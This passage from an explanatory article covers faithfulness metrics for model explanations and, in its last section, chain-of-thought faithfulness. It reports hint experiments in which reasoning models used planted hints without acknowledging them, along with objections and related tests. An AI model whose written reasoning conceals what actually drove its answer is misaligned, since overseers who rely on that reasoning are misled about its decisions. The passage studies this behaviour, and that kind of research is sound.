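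In practice, the tests sometimes disagree. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, compared how different metrics rank the same explanation methods. Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC and sufficiency, agreed strongly. Another correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the others.

In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradients have better comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven datasets but worse sufficiency on five, though those five differences are small (at most 0.015). LIME is best on both measures on six of the seven datasets, so measures that order the methods differently can still rank the same one first.

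Selbæk and Hammer compared metrics by deliberately damaging explanations. Infidelity failed to detect explanations whose scores they had shuffled, and measures of simplicity ranked damaged explanations above intact ones. A metric that can't detect known damage is a poor measure under any definition of use. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, however, can disagree even when both are working properly.

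### Faithfulness as a probability

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) made a more formal proposal in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They split faithfulness into two probabilities. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, and let X′ be another input drawn from the data:

consistency = P( f(X′) = f(x), given that e(X′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = P( f(X′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of X′ )

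Consistency is low if people with different decisions receive the same explanation. If the hospital told every patient "we compared your marker with your baseline", consistency would be 50%, because half the patients have the disease. Sufficiency is low if the stated reason also holds for many people with a different decision. Both measures give graded scores, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, and neither requires deleting a feature.

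For a positive diagnosis, the reason "your marker is above average" has a sufficiency of 84%. The reason "your baseline is below average" has 50%, which is no better than chance, and "your marker is above your baseline" has 100%. The baseline, which is the suppressor, therefore gets no credit on its own but full credit as part of a comparison. The 50% figure depends on drawing real patients. It would be 68% if we combined low baselines with markers from the whole population.

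Unlike deletion tests, the measure also can't guarantee that a stated reason had any influence on the output, because Dasgupta and colleagues use only realistic inputs. The reason "your laboratory test was positive" has a sufficiency of 100% because the test always agrees with the diagnosis, even though the model never reads the test result.

### Hints and the written reasoning of language models

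Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text can leave out something that affected the answer and still look like a direct record of the model's reasoning. Researchers test for such omissions by planting hints.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a prominent experiment of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A model counted as having used the hint if it chose the hinted answer only when given the hint. Its reasoning counted as unfaithful if it then did not acknowledge the hint. Across six kinds of hint, and after a correction for answers that changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek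 R1 39%.

This test defines use as influence, as does the test of whether editing a baseline changes the diagnosis. The definition is narrow because it counts only a switch to the hinted answer. A model that would have chosen A anyway may still have relied on the professor when it stopped checking, and the test can't detect this. The test also misses a model that treats the hint as a trap and changes to a different answer, even though the hint influenced it.

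Calling written reasoning unfaithful also assumes that it should mention everything that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since a short text can't report everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could write more. The disagreement is the same as the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it concerns sentences instead of pixels.

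The objection is weaker when the hint alone decided the answer. If a model switches to A because of the professor's hint and then gives a calculation as its only reason, a reader will be wrong about why it chose A, no matter how short its explanation had to be.

Hint tests also don't show whether the model needed the reasoning it wrote. To test this, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The effect varied widely between tasks. The evaluation organisation METR reported that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models almost always did that work in the visible text (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). A one-line hint from a professor doesn't need working through, so low rates of acknowledgement for simple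 hints may not apply to more complicated ones.
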